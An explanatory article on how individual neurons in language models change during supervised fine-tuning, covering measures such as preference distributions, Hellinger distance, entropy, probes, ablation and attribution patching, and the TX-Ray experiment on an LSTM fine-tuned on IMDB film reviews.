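# How individual neurons in language models change during supervised fine-tuning

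## What is a neuron in a language model, and what does fine-tuning change?

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to pieces of text, usually to the next word or part of a word. Its neurons are small computing units, and even a modest model has tens of thousands of them. Developers first pretrain the model on a large body of mostly unlabelled text, then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of examples, so that it classifies reviews, answers questions or follows instructions. Fine-tuning changes the network's numerical weights, which changes how its neurons behave. Afterwards, a neuron may respond to the same words as before, to more or fewer words, to different ones or to none.

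*TX-Ray* (Rethmeier, Saxena and Augenstein, 2019) was the first attempt to follow these changes neuron by neuron. It recorded which words each neuron of a small language model responded to most strongly, before and after training on labelled film reviews. Such records are meant to show what a model keeps from pretraining, what it loses, and whether it has fitted its training examples too closely.

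### From tokens to the MLP block

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a lookup table turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (768 of them in the smallest version of GPT-2). The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The attention block brings in information from other tokens, so the vector for "bank" differs between a text on rivers and a text on loans. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, also called the feed-forward block, then processes the vector at each position separately. Each block adds its result to the vector rather than replacing it, and researchers call the running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

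The neurons sit inside the MLP block. Let x be the vector that enters the block at one token position. Neuron i has an input weight vector wᵢ and an output weight vector vᵢ, and it computes

hᵢ = f(wᵢ · x)

The dot product wᵢ · x is large when x points in roughly the same direction as wᵢ. The function f is fixed and nonlinear; the simplest choice, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The result hᵢ is a single number, the neuron's activation for this token in this context. The neuron adds hᵢvᵢ to the residual stream, and the block's output is the sum of these contributions over all its neurons. (Many models also add constants called biases, which don't affect the argument.) So wᵢ determines which inputs the neuron responds to, and vᵢ determines the effect of its response. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024)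 describes one neuron that activates almost exactly when the previous token contains a comma, and another that activates in medical texts.

Newer models mostly use a gated neuron, which has a third weight vector gᵢ:

hᵢ = Swish(gᵢ · x) × (wᵢ · x)

Swish is a smoothed relative of ReLU. The Llama, Mistral, Qwen and OLMo models examined in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) have neurons of this form, and Google's Gemma models use a close variant. When gᵢ · x is large and wᵢ · x is strongly negative, the neuron's activation is strongly negative too, and the neuron subtracts vᵢ from the residual stream instead of adding it. Gerstner and Schütze also point out that flipping the signs of both wᵢ and vᵢ doesn't change the neuron's behaviour, so the sign of an activation is a convention. Searching only for the highest activations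 can therefore miss half of what a gated neuron responds to.

### Three things called a neuron

Some researchers use "neuron" for something other than a hidden unit of the MLP block. The survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) uses it for any single dimension of any component's output. By that definition, one layer of BERT base, a transformer that Google released in 2018, has 768 neurons, which are the coordinates of the layer's output vector. These are different from the layer's 3,072 MLP hidden units. Rethmeier and colleagues use the word for 1,500 hidden units of an LSTM, an older kind of network that processes text one token at a time and carries a memory forward from each token to the next.

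An MLP hidden unit has its own input and output weights, and the function f acts on it alone. A coordinate of a layer's output is a running total with no such weights. Every neuron in every earlier layer may have added to it, so setting it to zero removes part of all those contributions at once. An LSTM unit feeds back into its own layer at the next token, so changing one unit at one token can alter the activations of all the others at every later token. A transformer's MLP neuron can influence later tokens only through the attention blocks above it. A finding that fine-tuning silences some share of LSTM units is therefore not, on its own, evidence that it silences the same share of MLP units. In work on transformers, "neuron" usually means the MLP unit, but older papers may use it differently.

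### Pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and LoRA

During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, or in BERT's case a hidden token, across a large corpus. A loss function measures how little probability the model gave to the right answer, and after each batch of text an optimiser adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss. This produces a base model. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the procedure on inputs paired with the developer's desired outputs. Older experiments put a small classifier on top of the model and train on labels such as "positive" and "negative". For today's chat models, the desired output is normally a written reply, which the model learns to reproduce token by token. The instruct models that companies release as assistants usually go through SFT and then preference training, which uses judgements about which of two answers is better. A checkpoint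 is a saved copy of the weights at any point in training.

In full fine-tuning every weight may move. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a cheaper method that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For a weight matrix W, the model uses

W′ = W + BA

where B is tall and narrow, A is short and wide, and their shared dimension r, the rank, is small. In the medium-sized GPT-2 the input matrix of one MLP block has 4,096 rows, one per neuron, and 1,024 columns, which makes about 4.2 million weights. With r = 8, B and A together have 40,960, or about 1% of that. B normally starts at zero, so the model begins fine-tuning with exactly the behaviour of the base model. The low rank also restricts what can happen to individual neurons. Row i of W′ is the old wᵢ plus some mixture of the same eight rows of A. All 4,096 neurons in the block have to shift within the same eight directions.

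A neuron can also change its responses without any change to its own weights. Fine-tuning alters the layers below it, so the same token in the same sentence arrives as x + Δx. If the neuron's input weights have moved by Δwᵢ, then wᵢ · x changes by

Δwᵢ · x + wᵢ · Δx + Δwᵢ · Δx

and the middle term does not depend on Δwᵢ at all. Suppose a developer applies LoRA to the attention blocks only. Every MLP neuron then keeps its weights to the last digit, and may still respond to different words afterwards. The reverse can happen as well: the weights move and the preferred words stay the same. Comparing a neuron's weights across checkpoints and comparing its activations are therefore two separate measurements.

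### Why neuron 500 keeps its number

Either comparison assumes that neuron 500 after fine-tuning is in some sense the neuron that had that number before. This assumption fails between two separately pretrained models. An MLP block's output is a sum over its neurons, and the order of the terms doesn't matter, so swapping neurons 7 and 500 along with their weight vectors doesn't change the function the block computes. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, count 10³⁴⁹⁸ such reorderings for a simple network with three layers of 512 units, and note that only the random seed determines which of them training arrives at. Separate runs often learn largely the same features, according to Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, but in an ordinary layer the random starting weights determine which neuron learns which feature.

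In language models, looking for each neuron's counterpart in another model undoes only a small part of the shuffling. Gurnee and colleagues took five GPT-2 models with the same architecture and training data but different seeds. For every neuron in one model, they searched each of the others for the neuron whose activations correlated best with it over 100 million tokens. They then subtracted a baseline, which was the best correlation they could get from a randomly rotated version of a layer. In the medium-sized model, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) beat this baseline by more than 0.5, compared with 4.16% in the small model. They concede that they had no principled way to choose this threshold, but most neurons in one model still seem to have no close single counterpart in another. If the two models do share most of their features, they must often spread them over neurons in different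 ways.

Fine-tuning, by contrast, starts from the pretrained weights. Neuron 500 begins with the weights it had at the end of pretraining and changes in small steps, none of which reorders the neurons in the layer. This is consistent with experience in model merging, where practitioners can often combine several models fine-tuned from one base by simply averaging their weights. Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, attributes this in part to pretraining having already fixed the arrangement of neurons. Models from separate starting points generally need their neurons matched before averaging.

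Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) offer more direct evidence in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, though it comes from pretraining. They analysed publicly available checkpoints of five small GPT-2 models, taken after 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 training steps, and found that around 5% of neurons had a close match in another model. Of the neurons with a match at one checkpoint, over 80% still had one at a later checkpoint. If training had scrambled the neurons' positions between checkpoints, the figure would have been near 5%. It was over 90% in the last two layers and lower in the lower-middle layers. A neuron's number therefore identifies the same unit at both checkpoints, but finding out whether that unit still does the same job takes an experiment.

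### Overfitting, memorisation and generalisation

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on four film reviews. "A wonderful film by Ortega" and "Wonderful acting throughout" are labelled positive, and "A dull script" and "Dull, and far too long" are labelled negative. If the model learns to connect words of praise with the positive label, it generalises, and will also correctly label "A delightful comedy", which was not among the four. But it could also store a link between the name Ortega and the positive label, which works on the training review but would lead it to mislabel "Ortega's dullest film yet" as positive. This is memorisation, in which the model answers from a stored example or association when a general rule, or the text in front of it, calls for a different answer.

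A model overfits when its error on the training reviews keeps falling while its error on held-out reviews, which the developer has kept out of training, stops falling and begins to rise. Memorisation can cause overfitting, but a model may also memorise a handful of odd examples while its held-out error is still falling. Memorisation is not a fault in itself, because a model cannot work out the capital of Australia from a general rule and has to store it.

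Rethmeier and colleagues use the term more loosely when they write of neurons that "overfit to few preferred features". A neuron that responds to very few words could be a trace of memorisation, like a neuron for "Ortega", or it could equally be a detector for "dull", which a good review classifier needs. The small number of words is not enough to distinguish the two cases.

### Narrow neurons and neurons that matter

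The word "specialised" is also ambiguous. Some authors mean that a neuron responds to few kinds of input, others that a particular task depends on it. A neuron that activates only on Hebrew letters is specialised in the first sense, but removing it should not affect how a model classifies English film reviews. By contrast, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that change how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Such a neuron can affect predictions on many subjects without representing any of them.

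The two properties also require different evidence, as Sajjad and colleagues stress. A researcher can list the inputs that activate a neuron, or train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property such as part of speech from the activations. These methods show what information the neuron carries, but not whether the model's answer depends on it. To test that, the researcher has to intervene. The simplest way is ablation, which means setting the activation to zero or some neutral value and checking whether the output changes. It is clearest to call a neuron specialised or general according to the range of inputs that activate it, and task-relevant if altering it changes the output on the task.

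Even the range of inputs a neuron responds to is hard to judge, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated kinds of input. One neuron might activate on legal text, DNA sequences and Hebrew script. The usual explanation is that text contains more distinct features than a layer has neurons, so training represents several features with overlapping combinations of neurons. A list of the words that most strongly activate a polysemantic neuron can make it look general even though each of its meanings is narrow. Fine-tuning may also remove one meaning and leave the others. Some researchers therefore prefer to track directions that span many neurons, which they extract with auxiliary networks called sparse autoencoders.

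## How can a neuron's preferences be measured and compared?

TX-Ray describes each neuron by a list of words, with a share for every word. Rethmeier and colleagues adapted the idea from computer vision, where researchers look for the images that activate a neuron most strongly. Those images are hard to combine into one meaningful picture, but words are discrete, so researchers can collect them over a whole corpus into one list.

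### From activations to a preference distribution

The researcher runs a corpus through the model and, for each token, records only the most active neuron in the layer. Each record contains the token, the neuron's number, and its activation. If the model is a classifier, the record can also include the text's predicted and true labels. Rethmeier and colleagues add each token's part of speech.

The next step groups the rows by neuron and word. Let μ(n, w) be the mean of the activations recorded for neuron n on word w. The neuron's feature preference distribution gives word w the share

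p(w) = μ(n, w) / Σ μ(n, w′)

where the sum runs over all words on which n was the most active neuron at least once. Suppose neuron 12 was the most active on "war" twice, with activations of 0.9 and 0.7, on "army" once, with 0.48, and on "great" once, with 0.32. The means are 0.8, 0.48 and 0.32, which sum to 1.6, so the shares are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

The formula uses means rather than totals, so it ignores how often each word came up. If neuron 12 had been the most active on "war" 2,000 times with the same mean, the share would still be 0.5. A single odd occurrence is enough to put a word on the list, possibly with a large share.

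### Hellinger distance and neuron length

The researcher now feeds the same text to the fine-tuned model and builds a second distribution for neuron 12. Let p be the distribution before fine-tuning and q the one after. The Hellinger distance between them is

H(p, q) = (1/√2) × √( Σ (√p(w) − √q(w))² )

with the sum over every word that appears in either list. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no word in common. Neuron length is simpler:

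l(p) = the number of words with a share above zero in p

Suppose that fine-tuning on film reviews changes neuron 12 as follows.

| Word | Share before | Share after | (√p − √q)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| war | 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 |
| army | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.054 |
| great | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.107 |
| dull | 0 | 0.3 | 0.300 |

The last column sums to about 0.961. Half of that is 0.480, and its square root gives a distance of about 0.69. The neuron has largely changed from war words to words of judgement, but its length is still 3. Length can also change a lot when the distance is small. If a neuron starts with "great" alone and ends with "great" at 0.98 and twenty other words at 0.001 each, its length rises from 1 to 21 while the distance is only 0.10. A study of fine-tuning therefore needs both length, which measures how many words the neuron responds to, and distance, which measures how far its preferences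 have moved.

Rethmeier and colleagues chose the Hellinger distance because it is symmetric, whereas the better-known Kullback-Leibler divergence depends on which distribution comes first. The Kullback-Leibler divergence also becomes infinite when a word has a positive share in the first distribution and none in the second, as "war" does here, and fine-tuning will often produce such cases.

The distance depends partly on how many words a neuron has. A neuron with one word before fine-tuning and one word after can only score 0 or 1, whereas a neuron with 200 words can also score in between. Rethmeier and colleagues observed that neurons with fewer words tend to have larger distances, and they warn against directly comparing neurons with different numbers of words. The formula also treats all different words as equally unrelated. A change from "great" to "superb" gets a distance of 1, and so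 does a change from "great" to "artillery". Computing the distance over parts of speech instead of words helps a little, because "great" and "superb" then count as the same, but so do "great" and "dull", since all three are adjectives.

### Shared, avoided and gained neurons

Some neurons are never the most active on any token, so their preference distribution is empty and their length is 0. TX-Ray sorts neurons by whether this is the case before and after training:

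- A shared neuron has a non-empty distribution both times.
- An avoided neuron has a non-empty distribution before training and an empty one after it.
- A gained neuron has an empty distribution before training and a non-empty one after it.

A neuron may also be empty both times, and TX-Ray has no separate name for that case.

The Hellinger distance works only for shared neurons. An empty distribution has no activations to divide by their sum, so there are no shares to put into the formula. If a researcher enters zero for every word instead, the result is always 1/√2, or about 0.71, whatever the neuron used to prefer, because the shares in the other distribution sum to 1. An avoided neuron would then look hardly more changed than neuron 12 in the example, and less changed than one that swapped "great" for "superb". Any average distance over a model therefore leaves out the neurons that changed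 most drastically, and a researcher has to report their number separately.

### What the most active neuron hides

TX-Ray's record is very selective. Rethmeier and colleagues ran 400,000 tokens through a layer of 1,500 neurons, which makes 600 million activations, and kept 400,000 of them. This keeps the analysis cheap, but whether a neuron has any recorded preferences now depends on the other neurons in the layer. Consider three neurons and four words:

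| | war | army | great | dull | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.53 |
| Neuron B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.78 |
| Neuron C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.48 |

Neuron B has the highest mean activation of the three, but its activation is only the second highest on each word, so its distribution is empty. TX-Ray groups it with neurons that never respond to anything.

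Suppose fine-tuning lowers neuron A's activation on "war" from 0.9 to 0.7 and changes nothing else. Neuron B becomes the most active neuron on "war" and counts as gained, although its own activations haven't changed. "War" drops off neuron A's list, although A still responds quite strongly to the word. If A's activation on "army" had also fallen below 0.8, A would count as avoided, even if it still responded to both words. The record also leaves out strongly negative activations, which matters for the gated neurons of newer models.

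### Entropy over words, languages and senses

An obvious remedy is to use every activation. Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025), in *TopK Language Models*, do this for the coordinates of a layer's output. For each neuron they add up its activations over all occurrences of a word, and divide by the total over all words to get a share p(w). They then compute the entropy of these shares, which they call token entropy:

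H = −Σ p(w) log p(w)

Entropy is 0 if all the activation falls on one word. Its maximum is the logarithm of the vocabulary size, reached when every word has an equal share. With natural logarithms, we can read e^H as an effective number of words. This number falls from 2.8 to about 2.5 for neuron 12, so the neuron has narrowed slightly, which we could not see from its length of 3.

Neuron B would have a full distribution under this method. However, the shares come from sums, so common words count for more than they do in TX-Ray. A neuron that responded equally to every token would reproduce the word frequencies of the corpus. The formula also assumes that activations are not negative. Entropy measures only how narrow the preferences are, so it would stay the same if film words replaced all of a neuron's war words in the same proportions.

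Words are not the only possible categories. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, apply entropy to languages, in a measure they call language activation probability entropy, or LAPE. For each neuron and each language k, they calculate pₖ, the proportion of tokens on which the activation is above zero. They divide these proportions by their sum to get p′ₖ, and compute

LAPE = −Σ p′ₖ log p′ₖ

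A neuron that is active on 60% of Chinese tokens and on 3% each of French and Spanish tokens has normalised values of about 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045. Its entropy is 0.37, compared with 1.10 for a neuron that is equally active in all three languages. A neuron active on 0.06%, 0.003% and 0.003% of tokens would also have an entropy of 0.37, though it hardly ever activates. Tang and colleagues therefore take the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy and also require a high activation probability in at least one language. The threshold for this probability was 0.515 in the largest Llama 2 model.

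In a gated neuron, Tang and colleagues test only whether the gate, Swish(gᵢ · x), is positive. LAPE therefore measures how often the gate is positive, not how strongly the neuron activates or with which sign. Tang and colleagues also tried using mean activations instead of probabilities, but zeroing the neurons this version selected for one language did more damage to other languages. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) applies the original formula to neurons and a variant of it to sparse autoencoder features.

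A researcher could also use the senses of a word as categories, such as "bank" in texts about rivers and in texts about loans. TX-Ray counts both as the same feature, so a neuron that switched from one sense to the other would get a Hellinger distance of 0. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) reports that in GPT-2, 67.3% of the neurons that detect a particular word form hardly distinguish its senses, and only 0.1% clearly select one. A preference for a word is therefore usually a preference for its spelling and may not reflect a concept.

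### Mean differences between two conditions

If the researcher already knows which contrast matters, there is no need to list words at all. For positive and negative film reviews, the mean activation difference of neuron i is

dᵢ = mean(hᵢ on positive reviews) − mean(hᵢ on negative reviews)

Comparing dᵢ in the base model with dᵢ in the fine-tuned model shows whether the neuron separates the two labels more sharply after fine-tuning. For properties with more than two values, such as grammatical case, *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) adds up the absolute differences over all pairs of values and ranks neurons by the total. This requires only averaging and sorting, but neurons with large activations tend to have large differences too, unless the researcher divides each difference by the usual spread of that neuron's activations.

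A neuron's measured preference depends on which examples are compared. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, discuss the search for a neuron that responds to politicians. If the comparison set contains only the names of other people, a neuron for political content in general will look like a politician neuron. So will a neuron for people of any kind if the set contains random tokens, because few random tokens are about people. Similarly, averaging activations over whole texts makes a neuron for French nouns look like a neuron for French.

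### Ranking neurons with a probe

A probe combines many neurons at once. Durrani, Sajjad and Dalvi (2021), in *How transfer learning impacts linguistic knowledge in deep NLP models?*, train a linear classifier to predict a property such as part of speech from the coordinates of all layers' outputs, 13 × 768 of them in BERT base. The classifier has a weight θ for each combination of neuron and label, and training minimises

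loss = −Σ log P(correct label) + λ₁ Σ|θ| + λ₂ Σθ²

The λ₁ term pushes many weights to zero, so the probe relies on few neurons. The λ₂ term penalises large weights and spreads weight across neurons that carry similar information. Durrani and colleagues rank neurons by the size of their weights, then retrain the probe on the top-ranked neurons until they find a small set that makes it nearly as accurate as using the whole network does. They do this before and after fine-tuning and compare where the top neurons are.

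A low weight doesn't prove that a neuron lacks the information. If two neurons carry the same signal, the probe may put most of the weight on one before fine-tuning and on the other afterwards. The top-ranked neurons can therefore change even though the information hasn't moved. Durrani and colleagues also check how much the probe has learned by itself by computing its selectivity, which is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on labels assigned to words at random. A probe with 95% accuracy on parts of speech and 90% on random labels has mostly memorised which word goes with which label.

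Antverg and Belinkov found that a probe's accuracy is also a poor measure of the quality of its neuron ranking. They tested two kinds of probe on 156 combinations of language, grammatical property and layer in a multilingual BERT. In about half of them, one kind of probe did better with a random or reversed ranking than the other did with its own. They then altered the top-ranked neurons and observed the model's predictions. Compared with the probes' rankings, the simple ranking by mean differences more often picked out neurons that the model used, although it was not the best for probing.

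A probe on a single neuron reduces to a threshold on its activation. Gurnee and colleagues measure the precision of this threshold (the fraction of tokens above it that have the property) and its recall (the fraction of tokens with the property that are above it). A neuron for French nouns, tested as a detector of French, has high precision and low recall. High recall with low precision means the neuron responds to something broader than the property, or to several unrelated things. Unlike a probe's weights, precision and recall tracked across fine-tuning would show whether a neuron has narrowed or widened with respect to one property.

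### Reading the words a neuron promotes

All the measures so far concern what activates a neuron. To see what it does to the output, a researcher can multiply its output weights vᵢ by U, the final matrix that turns the residual stream into a score for each token:

rᵢ = U vᵢ

The result has one entry per token in the vocabulary. When the activation is positive, the neuron raises the scores of tokens with large positive entries and lowers the scores of tokens with large negative entries. For *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (2022), graduate students examined the 30 tokens with the highest entries for each vector and noted a pattern if at least four of them had something in common, such as being mammals or past-tense verbs.

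The bottom of the list can be as informative as the top. In the five GPT-2 models discussed earlier, Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that promotes numbers between 1700 and 2050, mostly years, and another that suppresses tokens containing an opening bracket. They also report that the neurons that change how evenly the model spreads its probability have output weights almost at right angles to the token directions in U. The list of words for such a neuron is close to meaningless, even though the neuron affects the model's predictions. The method also ignores what later layers do with the neuron's contribution, so it is more reliable near the end of the network.

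A variant of this method can be used instead to guess which word a neuron responds to, without running any text. *Flash Interpretability* (Davies, 2025) applies the final matrix to the input weights wᵢ of all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, which takes less than eight seconds on one graphics card. Davies checked two neurons by fixing their activations at chosen values. Strongly positive values of the "dog" neuron raised the probability of "dog" after "My favourite animal is" to over 0.9, while strongly negative values of the "California" neuron raised the probability of "California". The input weights identified the right word in both cases, but did not show whether positive or negative activations would make it more likely.

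Taking only the top word also hides whether a neuron is polysemantic. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) describes a way to split one neuron's weights into several components, each with its own list of words. For one neuron in Google's Gemma 2 2B, the components included time expressions, negation, and user-interface programming terms. Fine-tuning could remove the negation component without changing the top word in the neuron's combined list.

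### Ablation and activation patching

Measuring how much the model's answer depends on a neuron takes an intervention. Let L be a number that summarises the output, for instance the log-probability of "positive" minus that of "negative". The effect of ablating neuron i is

effectᵢ = L(with hᵢ set to 0) − L(unchanged)

For some neurons zero is an unusual value, and the resulting damage may only show that the network cannot cope with strange inputs. Activation patching avoids this by taking the new value from another text. The researcher picks a pair of prompts, such as "a wonderful film" and "a dreadful film", runs the model on both, and then runs it on the first again with neuron i held at its activation from the second:

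effectᵢ = L(first prompt, with hᵢ taken from the second) − L(first prompt)

The comparison isolates whatever differs between the two prompts, and has to be repeated over many pairs before it says anything about a task.

Both methods need controls. In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, the researchers ablated groups of 142 neurons in GPT-2 that were selective for one of two senses of a word, and measured the change in perplexity, which rises as a model predicts text less well. Ablating the neurons for sense B raised perplexity by 2.62 on texts with that sense and by only 0.10 on texts with the other. Ablating the neurons for sense A raised it by 0.55 on texts with that sense and lowered it by 0.10 on texts with the other. But ablating random neurons lowered perplexity by 0.64 and 0.32, so the result for sense B is much more convincing than the result for sense A, which is no larger in size than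 chance can produce.

A small effect can also mislead. If two neurons do the same job, removing either one may change nothing, while removing both breaks the behaviour. The effect of removing several neurons together is therefore not simply the sum of their individual effects.

### Attribution patching

Activation patching requires a separate run of the model for every neuron. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, calculate that for a prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, there are 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and token position to test. Attribution patching estimates all of them together. Let a be the neuron's activation on the first prompt and a′ its activation on the second. Then

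effectᵢ ≈ (a′ − a) × ∂L/∂a

The derivative ∂L/∂a is the rate at which the output measure L changes as the neuron's activation a changes. For each prompt, one run of the model gives the activations of all neurons, and one backward pass (the computation that training uses to adjust weights) gives the derivatives.

For example, if a neuron has an activation of 2.0 on "wonderful" and 0.5 on "dreadful", and the derivative is 0.4, the estimated effect is (0.5 − 2.0) × 0.4 = −0.6. This estimate treats the rest of the network as linear, although it is not. Kramár and colleagues describe two cases where the method misses important components. One is saturation, where the output barely reacts to small changes but does react to large ones. This mostly affects the attention blocks. The other is cancellation. Suppose a neuron has a direct effect of +1.00 and an effect of −0.90 through later layers, so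 its true total effect is 0.10. If the method overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 11%, the estimated total shrinks to 0.001 and the method misses the neuron. Kramár and colleagues reduce the problem by blocking the derivative through one layer at a time and averaging the sizes of the resulting estimates. They also recommend using attribution patching only as a filter, then testing the highest-ranked candidates with real patching.

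Such checks seem necessary. For connections between components rather than neurons, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports only a weak relation between estimated and true effects (R² = 0.27), with estimates about twice as large as they should be. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to the curvature of the network after the component. The shape of the neuron's own activation function is a bad guide to it, with a correlation of just 0.04. For a single neuron, their correction adds

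½ × (a′ − a)² × ∂²L/∂a²

to the estimate. If the second derivative in the example is 0.2, the correction is about +0.23 and the estimate moves from −0.6 to roughly −0.38. Zhang and Wang use the size of the correction relative to the original estimate, here 0.38, as a reliability score. Near 0 the simple estimate is probably sound, and near 1 the error may be as large as the estimate. Computing the correction costs about three times as much as a backward pass, so they apply it only to components with a poor score. Another option, which *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes, is to average the derivative over several points between the two activations.

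The formula also shows why a neuron can become task-relevant without changing its preferences. The effect is the activation difference, which depends on what the neuron responds to, multiplied by the derivative, which depends on the layers above it. Suppose fine-tuning raises the derivative from 0.02 to 0.4, while the neuron's activations on the two prompts stay at 2.0 and 0.5. Its estimated effect grows twentyfold, from −0.03 to −0.6, even though its preference distribution may not have changed at all. *Beyond Static Interpretability* (Chen, Zhu and Wang, 2026) therefore warns against choosing which neurons to fine-tune from their effects in the base model alone. To learn how a neuron's role has changed, a researcher must measure its effect before and after fine-tuning.

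The table sorts the measures by the kind of evidence they provide.

| Measure | Kind of evidence | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference distribution with Hellinger distance and length | Input preference | The words on which a neuron is the most active, and how they change | Responses that are never the strongest in the layer |
| Entropy over words, languages or senses | Input preference | How narrowly a neuron responds | A change of preferences that leaves the spread the same |
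| Mean activation difference | Input preference | Whether a neuron responds differently in two conditions | Other differences between the two sets of texts |
| Probe weights | Readable information | Which neurons help a classifier to predict a property | Whether the model uses the information |
| Output weights read through the final matrix | Output effect | The tokens a neuron directly promotes or suppresses | Effects that pass through later layers |
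| Ablation and activation patching | Causal role | How the output changes when the activation changes | Neurons with duplicates |
| Attribution patching | Causal role, estimated | Approximate effects of all neurons at once | Effects that saturate or cancel out |

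## What happened to 1,500 neurons in the first such experiment?

Rethmeier and colleagues tested TX-Ray on a single LSTM with 1,500 neurons. They pretrained it to predict the next word on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles with about two million tokens. They then ran the unchanged network on IMDB film reviews, and finally fine-tuned it to classify those reviews as positive or negative. At each stage they recorded the most active neuron for every token and built the preference distributions from these records.

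The reviews come from the *Large Movie Review Dataset v1.0* (Maas, Daly and colleagues, 2011), a public dataset with 25,000 reviews for training and 25,000 for testing, half of them positive. No film has reviews in both sets, so a model gains little on the test set by memorising words specific to one film, according to the dataset's notes.

For the last stage, Rethmeier and colleagues added a small classifier, which takes the LSTM's activations at the end of a review and computes the probability that the review is positive. They froze the word vectors and dropped next-word prediction, so only the labels could change the LSTM. They stopped training at an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of roughly 80% on the test set. They chose this moderate score to study fine-tuning before the model overfits, though they later describe some of the neurons as overfitted.

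### Pretraining and the first film reviews

Preferences changed most at the start of pretraining. Rethmeier and colleagues compared the network after 1, 48 and 49 passes through the Wikipedia text. Neuron 296 preferred "condition" after the first pass and quite different words after the 48th, but hardly changed between the 48th and 49th. Neuron 38 preferred "with" throughout. The network also learned to distinguish parts of speech during the early passes.

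Late in pretraining, 1,335 of the 1,500 neurons counted as shared between two checkpoints. When the pretrained network was first run on film reviews, 1,323 neurons (88.2%) had preferences on both the reviews and the Wikipedia text. Rethmeier and colleagues take the small difference as a sign that most of what the network had learned carried over to the new kind of text.

They also looked at individual neurons. Neuron 1360 responded to "no" in both corpora, and in the reviews also to "but", "dorothy" and "shots". They suggest that its sensitivity to disagreement is useful for judging reviews, and that it adapted to the new text without any fine-tuning. Neuron 637 responded to only a few words, including "unsatisfied" and "suspense", and its Hellinger distance between the two corpora was high. They conclude that this neuron was too specialised to transfer.

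But the network had the same weights in both cases. "Dorothy" may be on neuron 1360's list only because film reviews mention Dorothy more often than Wikipedia articles do. Neuron 637 may have lost a word because the reviews didn't contain it in a suitable context. If the two distributions come from different texts, a neuron can therefore get a high Hellinger distance without changing. Rethmeier and colleagues avoided this problem in the main comparison by using the same reviews before and after fine-tuning.

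### Half of the layer drops out of the record

After fine-tuning, 675 of the 1,500 neurons were shared, 85 were gained, and 740 had empty distributions. Rethmeier and colleagues call all 740 avoided and write that supervision made the network avoid nearly half its neurons.

Up to 92 of the 740 neurons counted as avoided may not strictly qualify, because an avoided neuron must have had preferences before fine-tuning. At least 1,323 of the 1,500 neurons had preferences on the reviews before fine-tuning, so at most 177 had none. Of these, 85 became gained neurons, which leaves at most 92 that had no preferences before or after.

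| | Preferences after fine-tuning | No preferences after fine-tuning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences before | 675 | at least 648 | at least 1,323 |
| No preferences before | 85 | at most 92 | at most 177 |
| Total | 760 | 740 | 1,500 |

The figures are bounds because the 1,323 neurons are those with preferences on both corpora, and a few others may have been the most active on some word in the reviews but never on one in Wikipedia. At least 648 neurons lost all their recorded preferences. The number of shared neurons fell by only 12 when the network first moved from Wikipedia to film reviews, so a change of subject matter is not enough to explain the loss.

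The 648 neurons did not necessarily fall silent, because a neuron that is always the second most active in its layer also has an empty distribution. Rethmeier and colleagues' published code can also record all activations, which would distinguish silent neurons from those that are active but never the strongest.

The training procedure may also have made the loss unusually large. The training objective no longer included next-word prediction, so nothing in it preserved neurons that had helped predict Wikipedia text but didn't help judge films. The word vectors were also frozen, so all of the changes had to occur in the LSTM and the classifier. Supervised fine-tuning of a chat model still trains it to predict the tokens of its replies, so it is more likely to preserve what the model learned about language.

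### The 85 gained neurons

Rethmeier and colleagues list the preferred words of six gained neurons, three with the highest total activation and three with the lowest. They left out very common words such as "the".

| Neuron | Total recorded activation | Number of words | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1,307.42 | 141 | great, james, superb, famous, strange, french |
| 1210 | 501.97 | 161 | original, overall, good, real, british, odd |
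| 125 | 299.12 | 77 | more, two, best, nice, favorite, rare |
| 1289 | 7.92 | 14 | terrific, dull, essential, celia, melancholy |
| 372 | 4.18 | 1 | walter |
| 688 | 0.48 | 1 | archer |

Neuron 200 responded to words of praise, but also to nationalities and the name James. Neuron 1289 responded to far fewer words, mostly judgements. Rethmeier and colleagues conclude that gained neurons with little activation are more specialised. They suggest that the "walter" neuron detects reviews of the television series *Breaking Bad*, whose main character is called Walter, and that the "archer" neuron detects reviews of the animated series *Archer*.

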